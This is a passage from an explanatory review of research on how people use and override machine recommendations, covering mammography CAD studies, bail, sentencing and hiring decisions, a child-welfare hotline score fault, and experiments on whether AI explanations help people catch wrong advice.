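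The second route is using marks as a diagnosis. The designers of early mammography software meant the marks only to draw attention to places a reader might have overlooked. If a reader had already decided to recall a woman for more tests, the absence of a mark was not supposed to change that decision. But some readers used the marks to decide whether to recall. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) describes about a month of observations in which readers explained their thinking aloud. One reader said she would recall a woman with dense breasts because of a mark, and would probably have let the case go without it. Other readers took the absence of a mark as evidence against a recall.

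The third route is a stricter threshold for unmarked findings. A reader working alone might recall a woman because of a faint shadow. With the software available, the same reader might provisionally decide against a recall, then let that decision stand when no mark appears. The reader has followed the instructions and never changed a decision because of a missing mark, so may not notice the stricter threshold. Workload can have the same effect, because a clinic can recall only so many women. If marks lead to extra recalls, readers have to be stricter about everything else.

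A remedy for one cause of these misses may not help with another. Making readers record a decision before they see the machine's marks encourages a full search, but a reader can still record "no recall" for a doubtful shadow because they know the marks will follow. The extra step also takes time, which could shorten the search.

### Why complacency explains only some of the misses

Alberdi and colleagues accept that people can become complacent, relaxing and leaving the work to the machine, but argue that complacency is the wrong explanation for many errors of omission. Researchers often attribute these errors to complacency, which makes training people to stay vigilant seem the natural solution.

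Alberdi and colleagues' strongest evidence is that readers who said they mistrusted the software were still affected by it. A reader who is unsure about an image and has no better source of information may use the absence of a mark to decide, even while thinking poorly of the software. The overload and threshold explanations don't depend on trust either. Relying on the absence of a mark can also be reasonable, since most unmarked images are normal. Alberdi and colleagues also cite Moray's objection that calling this behavior "complacency" blames the operator when the problem often lies in the tool's design.

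Some evidence still supports complacency as an explanation. In Skitka and colleagues' cockpit experiment, students who felt they could off-load responsibility to the aid made more errors of omission. Alberdi and colleagues don't measure how often each route occurs, so their account lists things to check for in a particular workplace rather than estimating what usually goes wrong.

### The 2004 mammography experiment

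The best-known evidence comes from early computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which was much less capable than current AI. Taylor and colleagues ran a British trial of one such program, R2 ImageChecker. Fifty readers judged 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer, and did so with and without the program's marks. The marks did not significantly change readers' average sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) or specificity (the share of healthy women they didn't recall).

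The program had missed too few cancers in that trial to show how readers responded to its misses. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The program had missed 20 of the cancers, making no marks on nine and marking only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the original trial judged the cases with the program's marks. They did so badly that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the marks.

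| Correct decisions | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers recalled 52% of the cancers when they had the computer's marks and 68% when they did not. Experienced readers re-examined six of the cancers and judged them probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six narrowed the gap to 61% against 73%, which was still significant. For cancers the computer had not marked at all, readers recalled 33% with its output and 54% without it.

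The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The group with marks recalled fewer women in every row of the table, whether or not the women had cancer. The marks may have made readers stricter, as the third route predicts, or these readers may have been stricter to begin with. A difference in strictness would not as easily explain why the gap was much larger for cancers without marks (25 percentage points) than for correctly marked ones (9 points).

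The readers also had reason to expect better from the program, which had performed well in the original trial. Nobody told them that it would miss far more cancers this time, and four of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five of the ten found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### An average that hid two effects

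Alberdi and colleagues looked at readers who judged the same cancer differently with and without the program's marks, and found opposite effects. For cancers the program had marked correctly, 147 decisions improved with the marks and 113 got worse. For cancers it had missed, 73 improved and 89 got worse. The net gain was only 18 correct decisions out of about 3,000, which may explain why the original trial seemed to show that readers ignored the marks. Many of the changes probably had nothing to do with the marks, since readers often change their minds about a difficult image.

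In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) examined which readers benefited from the computer's marks. They scored each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it unaided. They used regression to estimate how the marks changed the chance of a recall for each combination of skill and difficulty.

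With the program's marks, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct decisions across the group. The six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with the marks (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct decisions. The program had correctly marked most of the easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones.

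The harm to skilled readers is the less certain result because it rests on only six people and about 90 decisions. The researchers also chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared. They identified the most skilled readers from their unaided results, so some of the six may simply have had a lucky session, and those readers would be expected to do worse the next time, with or without marks. The researchers doubt that this influenced their findings much, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), and a test with 50 readers could easily have missed a modest one.

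Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports a recent prospective study in which AI also helped weaker readers, raising general radiologists' cancer detection rate to a level similar to breast specialists'.

Studies of individual spots on the images give more evidence that missing marks do harm. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes an analysis of 5,839 reports from the original trial. When the program had not marked a cancerous spot, readers using it were less likely to notice the spot or to judge it malignant. About 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer were for the wrong spot, with or without the program, so counting recalls alone overstates how often readers found the cancer. The chapter also summarises a study by Taplin and colleagues, in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice and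 recalled fewer of the visible but unmarked cancers when using CAD.

### Cancers that current systems miss

Recent reader studies find a similar effect with much better software. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, to judge 60 mammograms. The readers judged them first without AI and, six weeks later, with marks from Lunit, a commercial system. Forty showed cancer, and the AI missed 14 of those. On these 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

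The readers recalled fewer women even on the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, where specificity rose from 21% to 39%, much as in 2004. The AI may have made them less willing to recall women in general, but everyone used it in the second round, so something else about that round could also explain the change.

The scores beside the marks may be another reason, since a low score can reassure readers much as no mark does. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram with three AI marks, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it.

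The study also tracked readers' eyes and found some evidence that they searched less with AI. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the undetected cancers to readers searching less and pausing less often. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while readers' sensitivity fell by almost half. Unless the lost fixations were mostly on the cancers, readers probably also saw some of the cancers and dismissed them.

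Searching less is sometimes harmless. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but spent 5.4 seconds on the lesions instead of 4.4. Their accuracy rose, with the area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect) increasing from 0.93 to 0.97. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers said that low AI scores had probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. The same reassurance could lead them to miss a cancer that the AI scored low.

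Cancers that the AI does not flag may also be hard to find without a careful search. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either AI or human readers had missed, but not both. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed.

### Why rare targets make it worse

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a machine. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the searches, but 30% when they appeared in only 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and has proved hard to reduce. In cancer screening and baggage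 checks, targets appear in well below 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

Alerting software makes targets even rarer among the cases it doesn't flag. At the low threshold in the earlier example, the program leaves 5,950 of 10,000 mammograms unmarked, and ten of these show cancer. The cancer rate is therefore one in 595 among the unmarked mammograms, compared with one in 100 overall. If half of the 10,000 women had cancer, the same program would leave 3,500 mammograms unmarked, and 500 of them, or one in seven, would show cancer.

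Suppose ten more seconds of searching on each unmarked image would find half of the cancers in those images. When half of the women have cancer, each additional cancer takes a little over two minutes to find. At 1% prevalence it takes 3.3 hours, because the reader has to search 1,190 unmarked images for each cancer found. That may still be worthwhile for a screening programme, but a reader who skipped the extra search would almost never see anything go wrong.

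Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared participants who searched before seeing the software's marks with participants who saw the marks immediately. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and didn't raise more false alarms. This suggests that some of the misses in that task happened because people searched less when they saw the marks immediately.

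These misses also cause less harm in practice because cancer is rare, so the AI would have far fewer cancers to miss in routine use than in the study by Taib and colleagues. If the program in the example missed only ten cancers in 10,000 mammograms, a 32-point fall in readers' sensitivity on those ten would mean about three more missed cancers. Readers could make up for that if their sensitivity on the 90 marked cancers rose by just four points. But the women who benefited would not be the women who were harmed. Alberdi and colleagues warn that an aid can lower the average patient's risk while raising it for particular groups of patients.

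## Overriding recommendations, rightly and wrongly

Overriding a recommendation can help if the person has relevant information that the machine lacks, or notices that the machine has failed in this case.

Some wrong recommendations are so obvious that anyone who looked at them would correct them. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing software that set the price of a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that left thousands of products on sale for £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. But most wrong recommendations look much like right ones, so people usually need extra information to know when to override.

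### The broken-leg argument

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of information that justifies overriding a formula. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for such a rare event.

Meehl conceded a point to clinicians who trusted their own judgment over statistics, but his evidence mostly went against them. In about 20 comparisons he had reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians every time. In 1989, CogSci Summaries reports, Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that a clinician can beat a formula by spotting a rare fact, but concluded that clinicians are more accurate overall if they rely on the formula alone. Left to themselves, clinicians "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

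A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home. Most details that make a case feel special are harder to verify and less likely to determine the outcome. Every defendant and job applicant is unusual in some way, so a person looking for a reason to override the formula can nearly always find one.

Real exceptions are also rare, so even a perceptive user's wrong overrides can outnumber the right ones. Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no recommendations on 1,000 cases and is wrong on 20 of them, each time because of an unusual fact it doesn't account for, such as a broken leg. The user spots 18 of the 20, but also sees an exception in 10% of the other 980 cases. Of the user's 116 overrides, 18 are right and 98 are wrong. Adding the 2 errors the user missed, the pair makes 100 errors, compared with 20 for the machine alone.

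In general, overrides of yes-or-no recommendations improve on the machine only when:

(share of wrong recommendations overridden) / (share of right recommendations overridden) > a / (1 − a)

Here a is the machine's accuracy. To do better than a machine that is right 75% of the time, people must be more than three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the machine is right 90% of the time, they must be more than nine times as likely, and at 98%, more than 49 times. With a ratio of nine, the perceptive user would have matched a machine that was right 90% of the time.

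### Overrides in a used-car experiment

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides real numbers for this calculation. In the experiment, 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings from a German website were reasonable or too high. A language model advised them on each car, and three automotive experts supplied the right answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on 75% of them.

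Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. In 20.8% of trials they overrode right advice, and in 9.7% they overrode wrong advice. Since right advice was three times as common, these figures have to be divided by how often each kind appeared:

- Right advice overridden: 20.8 / 75 = 28%
- Wrong advice overridden: 9.7 / 25 = 39%

People were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, but they needed to be more than three times as likely to do better than the model alone. They made the right decision in 63.9% of trials, compared with 75% for the model. Overriding the same number of recommendations at random would have lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, to about 60%. Their ability to tell good advice from bad recovered about four of those points.

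The participants were amateurs who were paid a fixed amount, and nobody told them whether their decisions were right, so they had little incentive or opportunity to improve. They saw the advice together with the listing, so the data don't show how many overrides came from a firm opinion of their own.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether a more detailed display would help. The model had assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, while others also saw the two separate assessments, a written explanation, or all of these.

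| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate assessments added | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 67% |

With the richest display, participants followed right advice more often and caught fewer of the model's errors. They made more correct decisions because they agreed more often with a model that was usually right. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice stayed between 8 and 13 percentage points, with no steady improvement. If the model had been less accurate than its users, the same display would probably have lowered their accuracy.

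Showing people the separate assessments changed their behaviour only when the assessments agreed. Seeing agreement raised the share of right advice people followed from 71% to 80%, and cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25%. But agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed. The assessments also all came from the same model, so they were not independent. Participants might have learned to treat conflict between assessments as a warning if it had predicted errors and they had received feedback, but this experiment could not test that.

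### Turning against a machine, or towards it

People may also override good advice because they have seen the machine make mistakes. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do given their admissions data. Participants could stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen some of its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

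People have good reason to trust a model slightly less after it makes an error. Someone who has seen it get 90 out of 100 forecasts right should lower their estimate of its accuracy to about 89% after one more error. The participants went wrong by abandoning the model for something worse.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. People revising a numerical estimate moved further towards advice they thought came from an algorithm than towards advice they thought came from other people.

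The findings of aversion and appreciation are less contradictory than they sound. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen an algorithm make mistakes, whereas the people who showed appreciation had generally not seen any. Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another person's. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. People who override recommendations at work are usually more like the professionals, since they are experienced and are comparing the machine's judgment with their own.

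*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that the kind of task also matters. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and in cockpits, where someone could in principle know the right answer. They have mostly found aversion in forecasts of what people will do, such as whether a defendant will return to court. No forecaster can always be right about that, so even the best algorithm makes many visible mistakes. But the pattern is only a rough guide, and it may partly reflect what researchers in each field looked for. The radiologists in the knee-scan study were making diagnoses, yet they rejected the machine's advice about five times in six when it was right and they were wrong.

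### The outcomes nobody sees

In practice, an override often removes the evidence that would show whether it was right. This selective-outcome problem arises because courts see misconduct only among the defendants judges release, and firms see performance only among the applicants managers hire.

Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants, but a judge releases only 80 of them, and 12 of those 80 miss a court date or commit another offence, a misconduct rate of 15%. If the judge had released all 100, the rate would have been 12% if none of the other 20 misbehaved and 32% if all of them did. The judge's overrides could therefore have lowered the rate by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 3.

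Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made best-case and worst-case calculations like these for bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. Depending on the assumptions made about the people in jail, between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

They got a much more precise answer from the court's rota. Which judge handles a case depends on the time and the shift, so judges on comparable shifts see a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a risk score below a certain level, and the later conduct of those defendants shows how everyone below that level would behave if released. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers measured how misconduct changed with judges' release rates and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different score levels to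 estimate how much misconduct there would have been at any release rate if the algorithm had made the decisions.

They then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Otherwise, a judge would look worse at predicting misconduct just for preferring to release more people.

### Bail judges

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

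The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm and releasing the same number of people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10%, only about six judges, did better, but the estimates are too imprecise to say reliably how well any one judge performed.

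The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they must have benefited from information the algorithm didn't use. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that the extra information misled them. This roughly fits the broken-leg argument that a few people recognise real exceptions, while most see exceptions that aren't there.

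Meeting defendants probably didn't give the better judges their advantage, because judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Besides the risk scores, the report described the charges, where the defendant lived and any special concerns, such as signs of mental illness. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for serious violence while on release, detaining more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

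Judges may care about more than misconduct, although the law in this city allows them to consider only that risk. A judge with other aims would be falling short of the legal task, but not necessarily because of poor prediction. The results were similar when the researchers looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and violent offences.

Judges seem to respond to how a decision will look. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct changed little, so their extra caution did not make their use of the algorithm more effective. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not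 in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the judge, as well as the judge's beliefs about the defendant.

### Sentencing and the problem of other aims

Judges may legitimately consider more than the risk of another crime when sentencing, so overriding a high risk score isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied Virginia's use of risk scores, which the state introduced in the early 2000s for people convicted of non-violent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of prison or jail.

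Among people with scores just either side of the cutoff, those who received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people who received it.

Stevenson and Doleac dealt with missing outcomes by looking at whole groups instead of grading individual overrides. They compared all offenders eligible for a risk score with all those who weren't, whatever their sentences, before and after Virginia introduced the scores. This shows the overall effect of using the scores in sentencing, but not which overrides were mistakes. Virginia also scored sex offenders, but most of them stayed in prison for the whole period the data covered, so the researchers could not study their reoffending.

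Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell among non-violent offenders, and the overall incarceration rate did not change. Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they tend to get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The researchers estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In their published version (2024), they estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether judges were right to override the scores depends on the purpose of sentencing, which can't be determined from data on reoffending.

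Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail young people. If so, researchers who study bail may mistake leniency for bad prediction. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they examined defendants of different ages separately, so leniency towards the young is unlikely to explain their findings.

### Hiring managers and retail buyers

Hiring has the same problem of missing outcomes, and no rota assigns applicants to managers by chance. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for jobs similar to call-centre or data-entry work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they preferred. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms, where the median worker stayed only 99 days. Introducing the test increased the time workers stayed by about a quarter.

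The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

Hoffman and colleagues studied 445 managers and found that those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants to choose from, workers stayed about 6% to 7% less time if their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. The extra exceptions didn't seem to bring in more productive workers either, although only some firms recorded output per hour.

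The data for this comparison don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined would appear to have made an exception. The researchers found similar results when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

They also observed some of the missing outcomes, because managers sometimes passed over a higher-rated applicant and then hired that person in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one later stayed about 14% longer than the red one, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed only about 4% longer, an estimate too uncertain to show a real difference. The evidence against choosing red applicants is therefore stronger than the evidence against choosing yellow ones. This check covers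 only people who were eventually hired, and they may have been better than the applicants nobody hired.

A company can avoid many of these difficulties by running an experiment that compares results with and without overrides. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes such an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

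The average combined opposite effects. Overrides lowered profitability for products with mature or declining sales, but raised it for products with growing sales. A likely reason is that software has less sales history to learn from when a product is new, so a merchant is more likely to know something the data don't yet show. If so, the retailer could gain by allowing overrides only for growing products, without having to identify its best merchants.

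### A child-welfare hotline with wrong scores

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the estimated risk of the child's removal from home is high enough, the screen marks an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

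For some time after the launch, a fault made the software treat certain facts about families as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores. This gave them a benchmark for every call, whether or not anyone had investigated it, which avoided much of the selective-outcome problem.

Workers investigated 66% of the calls that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the mark. The difference is modest, similar to the one in the used-car experiment. Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After these investigations, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15%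 of the others.

The workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated calls with these scores about as often as calls with correct ones. They may have thought that missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit, and so wanted more evidence before disregarding a high score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could listen to the call and look up the family's records, which still showed the facts that the software had wrongly set to zero. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Someone who had always worked with a score might not have looked as carefully, and we can't tell from the study whether new staff performed as well.

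The recalculated score is an imperfect benchmark. It estimates risk, and a worker may have good reasons not to investigate even when that estimate is right. The records had also sometimes changed before the score was recalculated, for example when officials had since identified a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation added information that raised the score, the worker would appear to have recognised a danger that only the investigation revealed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

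People don't always respond when a tool's recommendations get worse. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised US immigration officers on whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, so officers saw many more recommendations to detain. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release. Unlike the hotline's fault, this change was deliberate, and officers may have taken it as an instruction.

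### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

Overrides can be unfair even if they are no less accurate on average. One example is selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it fits a stereotype about a group and reject it when it doesn't. An official might accept a high risk score for a member of an ethnic minority but look for reasons to doubt the same score for someone else.

In some courts, judges have overridden risk scores differently for black and white defendants. Virginia judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants with high risk scores than with black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities did not detectably increase statewide, but they did increase in the courts where the scores had the most influence. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate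 risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

After Allegheny County introduced the risk scores, hotline workers investigated more of the highest-risk calls about both black and white children, and the increase was slightly larger for white children. The neighbourhood's poverty rate made no clear difference to how often they investigated those calls.

Court records can't establish why judges treat people with the same score differently. A judge may be applying a stereotype, or may know other facts about the case that happen to differ between groups. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only the person's group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran such experiments in the Netherlands and published them in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In one, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, and it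 made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers then repeated the experiment with civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm. They did not find the same pattern, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

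## How the recommender's presentation changes what people catch

In the used-car experiment, the richest display made people agree with the model more often but did not help them spot its errors. Any way of presenting advice can change how often people accept advice in general, or how well they tell right advice from wrong.

When there are only two possible answers, the pair's accuracy is:

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

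- a is the machine's accuracy.
- r is the share of right recommendations that people accept.
- w is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept.

Suppose a new display raises both r and w by 10 percentage points. If the machine is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 8 points, although people are no better at judging the advice. If the machine is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change, and if it is right less often, accuracy falls. The gap between r and w is therefore a better guide than accuracy to whether a display informs people or only persuades them, though still a rough one, because the gap has to shrink as both rates approach 100%.

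### Explanations

Software can explain a recommendation by highlighting the words or facts that influenced it most, and a language model can write out its reasons. Researchers hoped that people would notice when the reasons made no sense and reject the advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had brought people closer to the machine's accuracy in eight earlier studies, but that no pair of person and machine had done better than the machine alone. At spotting fake hotel reviews, for instance, people alone scored 51%, pairs 75% and the machine 87%.

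Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the machine was about as accurate as people. It was right on 84% of reviews of beers and books, which participants had to judge as positive or negative, and on 65% of the law-school questions mentioned earlier. Everyone who had the machine's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Explanations brought no significant improvement on either the reviews or the law-school questions. On the beer reviews, participants scored 89% when they saw only the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong, on both the beer reviews and the law-school questions.

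The researchers also tried a display that gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the machine's confidence was low. People agreed with the machine less often in those cases, which helps only if they can then find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for the psychological reasons. They asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. The researchers altered the software's input so that its estimates were right only half the time, and showed about half the participants which facts about each car had influenced the estimate. Over twelve cars, participants gave up an average of 1.0 right answer and corrected 0.6 wrong ones.

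People who found the software more transparent corrected more of their wrong answers after seeing its advice, but also gave up more of their right ones (estimated effect 0.17 for each). The second figure combines opposing influences. Transparency seemed to directly reduce how often people gave up right answers (−0.26), but it also went with more trust in the software's competence (+0.21) and a stronger feeling that the software was responsible for the result (+0.22), which both pushed the other way.

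This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may appear, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not how transparent people felt the software was. People who trust software for other reasons may both follow it more and describe it as transparent. Receiving explanations had a correlation of only 0.11 with giving up right answers, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200.

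### Reasons written by language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of advice from the language model GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. The gains from seeing a single diagnosis (5.0 points) or a ranked list of five (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

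| Form of advice | Model right | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The table counts only the first diagnosis on each list, and the ranges arise because the researchers separated sound explanations from flawed ones.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow the model. That fits the comparison with the list but not the one with the single diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when shown the reasoning as when shown only the diagnosis. They were also no less likely to follow a correct diagnosis when the reasoning behind it was flawed (94% of the time) than when it was sound (91%).

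Another explanation is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its own diagnoses more accurate. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, and radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning and 96% with the list. But this check leaves out the cases where the format could matter most, and radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness. The model alone did better than every group of radiologists.

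Doctors may have accepted the list's errors at a high rate because five named options look complete, so they stop thinking of others. However, each format's wrong diagnoses came from only four to seven of the 20 cases, and those cases were not always the same across formats.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who could not easily check the answers. High-school graduates judged a language model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong. The percentages below are calculated from the precision and recall the researchers report.

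| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

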